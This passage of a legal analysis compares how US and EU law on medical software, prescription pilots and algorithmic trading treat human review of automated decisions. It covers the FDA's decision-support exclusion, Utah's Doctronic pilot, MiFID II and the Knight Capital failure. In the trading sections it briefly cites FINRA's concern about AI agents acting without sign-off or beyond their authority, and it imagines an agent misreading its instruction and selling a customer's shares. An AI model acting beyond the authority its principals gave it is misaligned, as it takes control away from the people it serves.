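States did not agree in November to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the Review Conference, and on 18 November ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states had to act to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the supporters of a binding text. Austria had called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, while Britain and China had asked more cautiously for a new mandate that all states could accept. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the talks, reports that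 a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but that the United States and Russia weakened the text. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, Russia still refused the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains undecided. Paragraph 25 therefore binds no state in December 2026, and because the group must act by consensus, any state can still prevent it from turning the paragraph into a binding rule.

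## Whether a clinician can review a medical recommendation

The argument about weapons is partly over whether a person can check a target after the machine has chosen it. US law on medical software depends on a similar check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has to decide whether a health professional can independently review the basis of a program's recommendation, but rarely whether the program is autonomous. If a professional can review that basis, and the program meets three other conditions, it is not a medical device and its maker can sell it without going through the FDA.

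### Four conditions for staying outside device law

Congress created this exclusion in 2016. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is part of the U.S. Code, a software function is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
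2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

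All four conditions depend on design intent. The last one also concerns the clinician's review, but it requires only that the software make that review possible. The software does not become a device because a doctor accepts every recommendation unread, and the exclusion does not require anyone to review them. Professional standards and malpractice law may separately impose that duty on the doctor.

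Software that fails a condition is still lawful, but its maker must follow the rules for devices, which for riskier products include giving the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale. The exclusion applies to each function separately, so one hospital program may contain both regulated and unregulated parts. The government can bring excluded software back under device law if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. In making that finding, it must consider, among other factors, whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the recommendation. It must also publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment before it acts.

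### The FDA's 2026 revision

The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in non-binding guidance. It issued a new version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a slightly corrected one, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the January text with the 2022 version and note that the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

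The main change is in how the FDA treats programs that give a single answer. In 2022 the FDA treated a program as a device if it offered one specific solution instead of a list of options. The agency still thinks such a program fails the condition on recommendations, but it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the FDA did not read the condition more broadly, and they point out that choosing not to enforce the rules lets the agency change its mind later.

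The FDA also lets makers explain their programs in less detail than before. It now recommends a summary of the general approach, written for the intended user, and warns against giving that user too much information. This helps companies protect proprietary algorithms. But a doctor who sees only one recommendation has no alternatives to compare it with, so the explanation matters more in the cases where the FDA has relaxed its enforcement. The guidance includes examples of single recommendations the FDA would accept, but no method for establishing that only one option was appropriate.

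Lawyers disagree a little about how far the revision goes. Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, particularly for software that produces risk scores. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) says the FDA has softened its stance on single recommendations but kept the same overall approach. The guidance supports Covington's reading on urgent decisions, where the FDA has relaxed its position very little.

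### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The FDA lists as a device any hospital program that reads patients' records and sounds an alarm when it detects sepsis, even if the program analyses no images or signals. The alarm gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a decision that a nurse or doctor has to make quickly. The FDA reasons that the nurse or doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation, and that people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they are in a hurry. The program would therefore still be a device if it printed its reasons beside the alarm.

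In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested one such program, made by the health-records company Epic, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A nurse looking at one alert could not have discovered this, which is why a regulator might want to examine such a program before it is used.

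The FDA does not specify how urgent a decision must be before the exclusion no longer applies. It will not enforce device rules against a program that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will enforce them if the same program predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. A prediction for the next month falls between these two cases, and the program's maker would have to guess or ask the agency.

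### A drug-interaction checker

The easiest case is a program that warns a doctor when two drugs should not be taken together. The FDA lists this among functions that are not devices, as long as the warnings come from approved labelling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources and the doctor can review their basis. If the program cancelled the prescription by itself, the exclusion would probably not apply, because the program would no longer be supporting the doctor's judgement.

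Software that supports decisions that are not urgent can also count as a device if the doctor cannot see the basis for its recommendations. The FDA compares two programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a doctor. The first ranks cancer drugs, gives the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it is not regulated as a device. The second ranks treatments for depression but does not supply the full reports or identify the closest matches, so it is a device, even though the two could use the same algorithm. In a third example, an algorithm suggests what to do after a mammogram. Although it was trained on 100,000 cases, it is a device because the doctor cannot see which information it used or which variables influenced the result.

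This gives makers a useful incentive to show their evidence. But the FDA's recommendations concern what the doctor receives, and a poor medical recommendation can come with a plausible explanation.

### A chatbot answering a patient

Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a medical chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. The chatbot tells her that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and links to the approved labelling. Software that gave a pharmacist the same answer could be excluded from the definition of a device, but the exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals. The FDA's position is that software making such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition, so the woman's ability to read the labelling does not change the chatbot's status.

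That does not mean the FDA would act against the chatbot. It refers makers of patient software to several other policies, and under some of them it does not act against low-risk products. It still cites one policy, on the clinical evaluation of software, that it withdrew on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. A chatbot's maker can also argue that the product was never intended for medical use, which is a stronger argument for a general chatbot than for one sold as a health assistant.

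### IDx-DR and a diagnosis without a clinician

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. Because it analyses medical images, it would have counted as a device even if a doctor had checked every result. But because no clinician would check them, the company had to show that the software was accurate by itself.

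*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. Existing clinic staff took the photographs after brief training. An independent reading centre then judged more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's results.

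The researchers could analyse 819 participants. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (a sensitivity of 87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (a specificity of 89.5%). The published paper gives adjusted figures of 87.2% and 90.7%. Both sets exceed the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the confidence interval for sensitivity is about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below the target. The software missed 25 people who should have seen a specialist. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative, which for many people with diabetes is no yearly eye examination.

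The FDA's authorisation did not settle who is liable for a missed case. The company accepted responsibility for the system's diagnoses and carried malpractice insurance. In 2019, the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failure and misdiagnosis. Neither the company's commitment nor the association's policy is a statute. A clinic can still be at fault if it uses the system on the wrong patients or ignores a referral.

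The FDA has since cleared other systems for the same task, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Their route was easier because the IDx-DR decision had created a category of retinal diagnostic software to which later products could claim equivalence. Most of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised, however, leave the interpretation to a clinician. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, for example, which the FDA authorised in April 2024, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis for clinicians to use with other findings.

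### Scales of medical autonomy

Several bodies have graded medical autonomy as SAE International grades driving. The American Medical Association's scale has the most practical effect because the association also maintains the billing codes that US doctors use. Since 2022 the scale has sorted AI services into three categories. Assistive software detects relevant data without analysing it. Augmentative software analyses or measures the data in a clinically meaningful way. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches conclusions without a doctor's concurrent involvement.

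The AMA subdivides autonomous software into three levels by what the doctor has to do next. At the lowest level, nothing happens until the doctor acts on the software's conclusion. At the middle level, the software starts the process but alerts the doctor, who can override it. At the highest level, the doctor has to take the initiative to contest what the software has begun. The AMA calls the software autonomous at all three levels, even though the doctor changes from a gate to a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms.

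Federal rules require health insurers and providers to use these billing codes in electronic claims, so the categories can affect whether and how a clinic gets paid, but they do not impose a human oversight duty. The categories may reverse the incentive seen with driver-assistance features. Autonomous analysis of retinal images has its own code, so a company that wants clinics to bill under it has a reason to call its product autonomous.

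The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017) covers medical electrical equipment with some degree of autonomy. It divides a clinical function into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, much as Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation. It then distinguishes the parts done by the operator from those done by the machine. The technical report helps manufacturers think about risk but has no legal force of its own.

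*Medical robotics* (Yang and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for surgical robots, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 1, the surgeon has continuous control and the robot assists. At Level 2, the surgeon hands over a specific task, such as stitching. At Level 3, the robot proposes strategies and the surgeon selects or approves one. At Level 4, the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at Level 5 it needs no human. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee and colleagues, 2024) applied the scale to 49 robots and found that 86% were at Level 1 and none was above Level 3. The FDA does not regulate robots by these levels, so a robot's move from one level to another does not in itself trigger a duty.

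### Rule 11 in the European Union

EU medical device law has no exemption for software whose output a doctor can check. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the decisions it informs and the harm those decisions may cause. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the product or the manufacturer's quality system before sale.

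In the *Snitem* case in 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The judgment concerned an earlier directive, but the present regulation has a similar definition. The drug-interaction checker is therefore likely to need outside assessment in Europe, whereas in the United States it can remain unregulated if the doctor can review its warnings. The sepsis alert is a device in both places, for the FDA because the nurse has too little time to review the alarm, and under Rule 11 because a mistake could kill the patient.

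Rule 11 classifies software by the harm it could cause, so autonomy alone does not raise its class. ChestLink, a Lithuanian program that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, received European certification in 2022 as a class IIb device, the same class as many programs that only advise. Under this system, a company has no incentive to add a nominal reviewer, but it also gets little credit for adding a good one. The class also helps determine whether AI software counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission proposed rewriting Rule 11 in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree before it changes.

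### Utah removes the confirmation step in stages

Since January 2026, Utah has been testing a service called Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions. A patient who already takes a medicine proves her identity, photographs the old label and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The software then approves the renewal or sends the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes the health-law scholar Michelle Mello, who considers most of the roughly 190 eligible medicines low-risk. But the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a mistake with either could be serious.

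The state made this possible by agreeing not to enforce certain rules on professional licensing and conduct. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), was signed in October 2025 for 12 months and can be extended once by up to a year. It preserves an injured patient's right to sue. It also protects a doctor from discipline merely for being the named prescriber of renewals that the software authorised, even if the doctor had no contact with the patient, so a prescription can be issued in a doctor's name without anyone having considered it.

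Doctors' review is to decrease in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must check each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. Doctors then review a sample of 5–10% each month. After the first phase, a doctor may not discover a bad renewal until the patient has already taken the pills.

The contract sets the threshold at the first 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) reported it as 250 decisions in each class of drug. If the classes are the nine headings in the contract's list of medicines, doctors would have to approve 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. The contract also sets no minimum rate of agreement between the doctors and the software. In a second Utah pilot, a company called Legion renews psychiatric medicines and needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and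 more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

Doctronic's early results would not have met that standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company's figure of 97% counts a recommendation as correct if either of two doctors accepted it. The second doctor looked only at cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

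State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that the software tended to be too cautious. The American College of Physicians replies that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently with real patients. It adds that a renewal request can reveal a worsening condition, which a doctor and the software might both miss if they work from the same short list of answers. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot had too few patients for this to rule out a rare harm.

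*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), citing the radio station KUER, counts only 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every order in July, though the company expected to move to full automation soon.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day on the grounds that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a sound reason in April, but the board was also worried about the later phases, which are meant to remove that review. The state has since kept expanding the experiment and had four such pilots by October (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician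 experiment expands*, 2026).

Utah cannot waive federal law. During the first phase, Doctronic could describe its software as decision support for the reviewing doctor, although the software also deals directly with patients. Once the software sends renewals to the pharmacy before a doctor sees them, no professional can review the recommendation in time, so the exclusion from device law is hard to claim. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Software may therefore meet the legal conditions for federal oversight without the regulator acting.

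### The federal bill on AI prescribers

Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in Congress in January 2025. The bill would let an AI system count as a practitioner entitled to prescribe a drug if a state authorises it to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. In July 2026, Perrone reported that state and federal rules still limited prescribing to licensed professionals. The bill will expire if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

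The bill would close the gap in Utah's arrangement by requiring the FDA's permission as well as the state's. Human oversight would be required only if the FDA or the state made it a condition, because the bill would not require a doctor to approve each prescription or monitor the system. As with Tennessee's rule on driving systems, the software could not pay damages. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello notes that courts have not yet settled who is liable when such a system causes harm.

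## Trading orders set with limited or no human intervention

EU law on automated trading gives human review much less weight than American device law, under which a program can stay unregulated if a doctor can review its advice. A firm can be engaged in algorithmic trading, and bound by all the duties that follow, even if a trader must approve every order before it reaches the market.

### The EU definition

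Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" "with limited or no human intervention". The parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems used only to route orders to trading venues (exchanges and similar markets), confirm orders, handle completed trades, or process orders without determining any parameter.

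The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) turns the vague word "limited" into something close to a yes-or-no test. Under Article 18, human intervention counts as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders "according to pre-determined parameters". One such decision is enough, however closely people attend to the other stages. The recitals keep the exception for software that chooses only the venue.

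This definition depends on how a firm actually uses its software, and it applies to individual parameters of individual orders. Software that could set prices falls outside the definition if the firm uses it only to route orders, whereas under the UN's text on weapons, the software's capabilities would matter.

### Four orders

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, treats an order as algorithmic trading unless people determine every parameter. Suppose a trader's screen shows a completed order to buy 5,000 shares at €20.10, and nothing happens until she clicks to accept it. A firm might argue that her click is more than limited intervention, but under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), her approval does not change the fact that an algorithm determined the price and quantity. If she changed the quantity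 to 3,000, the order would still meet the definition because the algorithm set the price.

If software shows only that shares look cheap, and a trader enters and executes the order herself, this is not algorithmic trading. The classification is less clear if the software suggests 5,000 shares at €20.10 and she copies both numbers into an empty form, because she has entered every parameter but may not have determined any of them.

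ESMA's briefing is not binding, and its reading gives the phrase "limited or no human intervention" very little effect. But Article 18 is binding and supports that reading, because the software made a decision when it generated the order. The click still affects the duties, because the Commission's technical standards exempt an algorithm from testing if it only generates orders that people then execute by non-automated means.

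A router that receives an order for 10,000 shares and picks the exchange to send it to, without changing anything else about the order, is outside the definition, even if it uses a sophisticated algorithm to compare exchanges.

If a router splits a 10,000-share order, sending 4,000 shares now and 6,000 a minute later, it has determined quantity and timing, so it is a smart order router and the trading is algorithmic. ESMA also includes a router that moves the unfilled part of an order between venues as prices change, cancelling and replacing the order each time. In both cases, a person may have made the entire investment decision. One reason to require oversight anyway is that a router that splits orders can fail to keep track of how many it has sent.

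The last order comes from an AI agent that a firm has told to "rebalance when sensible". The agent decides when to trade, what to sell and how much to buy, so it determines nearly every parameter. A lawyer for the firm could point to the words "pre-determined parameters" in Article 18 and argue that "when sensible" predetermines nothing. The argument has some support from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, which describes agents as pursuing goals "without predefined rules or continuous human intervention", according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). On the lawyer's reading, a more independent program would fail a test that a simple one meets.

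The argument should fail because Article 18 describes when intervention must count as limited but does not exclude other cases, and nobody intervenes in the agent's orders at all. ESMA's examples of algorithmic trading include rebalancing a portfolio in response to market conditions and strategies driven by machine learning. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by leaving out the last four words of Article 18.

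### Duties over a running process

Article 17 of MiFID II places the duties on the investment firm that trades. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets out the detailed technical standards. A firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains fully responsible for meeting those standards.

| Duty | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Notification | Tell its national regulator, and the regulator of the trading venue, that it trades by algorithm |
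| Testing | Test before deployment and before any substantial update, away from the live market, and have a person designated by senior management authorise the release |
| Pre-trade limits | Automatically block orders with an excessive price, value or volume, cap the number of messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person restarts it |
| Real-time monitoring | Have both the trader in charge and an independent risk function watch the trading while orders are going out |
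| Alerts | Generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the event |
| Kill functionality | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Competent staff | Employ enough people who understand the algorithms, and give risk and compliance staff the authority to challenge traders |

None of these duties requires a person to approve individual orders. People approve the algorithm before it runs, set its limits, watch it and stop it if necessary. In Baum and Laux's terms, they are on the loop, with some of the oversight done in advance. Unlike many human oversight rules, the duties also specify the skills and authority these people must have.

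An algorithm that completes 1,000 trades a second will make 5,000 in the five seconds before an alert has to appear, and somebody then has to read the alert. The law therefore relies on automatic limits to stop the worst errors, and it even restrains the human supervisor. ESMA distinguishes a soft block, which warns a trader who may then override it, from a hard block, which the trader must not be able to override alone or evade by splitting the order. To submit a blocked order, a firm needs its risk managers to verify it and a designated person to authorise it, for that trade only and in exceptional circumstances.

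Human oversight duties usually require that a person can overrule the machine, as a driver must be able to overrule a car. The rule for hard blocks on trading orders is close to the reverse, because the trader who wants to override the block may be the danger. The authority to let the order through belongs to someone in a different part of the firm who has less to gain from the trade.

### An American rule with no autonomy test

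The United States regulates much the same risk without defining algorithmic trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that provide this access to customers. Because market access triggers the rule, it applies whether a clerk types in each order by hand or an algorithm places it.

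The Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it stays responsible for them. It must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

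A firm cannot escape this rule by having a person click to send orders, and the SEC does not have to determine who set an order's price. A duty that applies regardless of autonomy might suit other sectors too. But the American rule requires less of the people involved. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, but the rule does not expressly require anyone to watch an algorithm in real time or to have a button that cancels its orders. A broker might need both for its system to count as reasonably designed, though it may learn this only when the SEC investigates.

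### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. Its router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how the router failed on 1 August 2012.

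SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and determined when Power Peg stopped, and never retested the function. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed the eighth server and nobody noticed. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the installation.

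At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it could no longer detect when a parent order was complete. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any control that could stop orders. Because the account held positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

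Knight's technology team then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Knight had stopped the orders by about 10:15, after 45 minutes. SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

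The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it, and no firm-wide capital limit that could stop orders automatically. Its main risk-monitoring tool relied entirely on people. The tool generated no automated alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system. Its chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which was not the certification the rule required.

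According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of what the error had cost, so the loss gave other firms a far stronger reason to improve their controls than the penalty did.

People, including senior staff, were supervising the process throughout but could not stop it in time because they did not know which part to stop. A rule requiring only that somebody monitor the system would have changed little. A second technician, or a limit that cut off orders automatically, would probably have prevented most of the damage.

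The case also supports the EU's decision to cover routers that split orders. Knight's customers had already decided what to trade, and the software only had to carry out their orders. A definition limited to algorithms that make investment decisions would have excluded SMARS. Under the current EU standards, the limit on repeated executions addresses this kind of failure. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order so that an algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. The kill function would have been of limited help, because cancelling unexecuted orders neither reverses completed trades nor stops the router from sending new orders. The standards separately require arrangements for shutting the algorithm down.

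### Why Regulation AT failed

American derivatives law nearly adopted an autonomy test. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, proposed Regulation AT. It would have classed trading as algorithmic if a computer determined anything about an order, including its venue, unless a person had manually entered every parameter and left the computer no discretion. The definition would have covered a trader who clicks to accept a suggested order and a router that picks only the venue.

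So many firms used software of this kind that the CFTC looked for another way to limit the rules. In 2016 it proposed to cover only those trading at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. By then the main dispute was over the obligations that the definition would trigger. Some trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time, and the original proposal would have let officials inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Firms regarded that code as one of their most valuable secrets. The 2016 version required the commissioners to approve such access, but the opposition continued.

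The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in 2020, rejecting its extra registration and source-code provisions. That December it adopted three Electronic Trading Risk Principles. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders before they trade, and must tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. These duties fall on the exchange and do not depend on whether an algorithm determined an order.

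The definition probably did not fail because of its breadth alone. MiFID II's definition is nearly as broad and has survived, but the directive lets a regulator demand a description of a firm's strategies and controls without expressly entitling it to the source code. A legislature that wants a broad definition may have to accept milder consequences for the firms that fall under it.

### What regulators have said about AI

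ESMA's February 2026 briefing contains the most detailed recent guidance on AI in trading. In it, ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor the technical standards specifically address AI, and recommends that firms cover it in their mandatory annual self-assessment. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up. If a model retrained itself every weekend and raised its typical order size by 1% each time, no single change would look important, but after a year its orders would be about 68% larger. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to consider retesting whenever they retrain a machine-learning component.

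The technical standards require compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions, which is difficult with a large neural network. ESMA also notes that algorithms must be testable and controllable. If a firm's agent is neither, the better view is that the agent is still an algorithm and the firm is breaching its duties.

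In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses much the same definition. The FCA Handbook's entry for *algorithmic trading* lists the algorithm's role and the limited human intervention as separate conditions. The FCA published a review of trading firms' controls on 21 August 2025 and emphasised that it introduced no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. CMS's *FCA*, a law firm's summary of the review, reports that most firms understood their obligations but that compliance varied significantly. An AI agent would therefore be subject to controls that are uneven even for conventional algorithms.

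FINRA has written more about agents than the other regulators but has not imposed new duties. Some brokers are exploring agents that devise trading strategies and execute orders with varying human oversight (InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*). The risks FINRA has identified include agents that act without human sign-off or beyond their authority (InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*). FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its annual oversight report, suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* says its rules are meant to be technology neutral and still apply when firms use such tools. A broker therefore has to supervise its agent under the existing rules, but FINRA lets the broker decide which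 actions need a confirmation step.

The SEC has moved away from special rules for AI. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive technology with investors. Its general rules remain, including the market access rule. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC in *Request for Information re Agentic Trading* how those rules apply when the AI agent belongs to the customer. They asked whether a customer's choice of a third-party agent alters, limits or removes any of the broker's obligations, and what obligations the agent's developer has.

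### A retail customer's agent at the broker's interface

Suppose a teacher connects an AI agent to her brokerage account through an interface the broker provides for software. She tells it to keep about 60% of her savings in shares and to rebalance when sensible. The agent then misreads a price and submits an order ten times too large.

If the order is for American shares, the market access rule puts the duty on the broker with access to the exchange. That broker must have controls designed to reject the order if it exceeds her credit limit or an appropriate size, and it can't pass those financial controls to her or the agent. Her own broker may send customers' orders through a larger firm, as other brokers did through Knight, and the rule then applies to the larger firm because it has the access. The rule doesn't depend on who or what composed the order, so on this point the answer to Foster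 and Sherman's question about the broker seems to be no. Other duties are harder to apply. Regulation Best Interest, for instance, covers a broker's recommendations to retail customers, and here the broker recommended nothing.

The agent's trading fits the EU definition, but Article 17 applies to investment firms, and a teacher managing her own savings is not one. The agent's developer is not one either if it only sells software. If the developer runs the agent as a service that manages her portfolio at its discretion, it may be providing portfolio management and need authorisation as an investment firm.

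The broker's position is unclear. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a trading venue must ensure that those clients comply with the trading rules, and must run its own controls on their orders. But ordinary online brokerage counts as direct electronic access only if the client can determine the fraction of a second at which an order enters the market and how long the order lasts within that time. An agent sending orders through a retail interface normally can't do this, even if it reacts faster than any human customer.

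ESMA's briefing may fill this gap. When one market participant's algorithm initiates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaging in algorithmic trading and responsible for meeting the technical standards. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* finds it unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant to cover only outsourced trading. ESMA's example involves two firms, and a teacher using an agent is not obviously a "market participant" in that sense. A broker may also be unable to tell whether an order came from her or her agent, unless its interface requires software to identify itself.

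ESMA believes that even a broker that does no algorithmic trading should have some controls against erroneous orders, so the controls in either jurisdiction should stop the oversized order. Neither set of controls would do much to stop a normal-sized order that made no sense for her. If the agent misunderstood "sensible" and sold all her shares in small, correctly priced lots, every order could pass the controls. Foster and Sherman asked whether the SEC had required or recommended guardrails such as funding limits and trade approval procedures. A funding limit would cap her loss, and an approval procedure would give her a chance to notice the mistake before the agent sold anything.

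## When human involvement in a decision about a person counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. When a person clicks to accept software's decision on a loan or job application, that click may take the decision outside Article 22, although a trader who clicks to accept a suggested order is still trading by algorithm under EU trading rules.

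### What Article 22 requires

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice identified three conditions for the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well she will work or whether she will pay her debts. The GDPR's examples of solely automated decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

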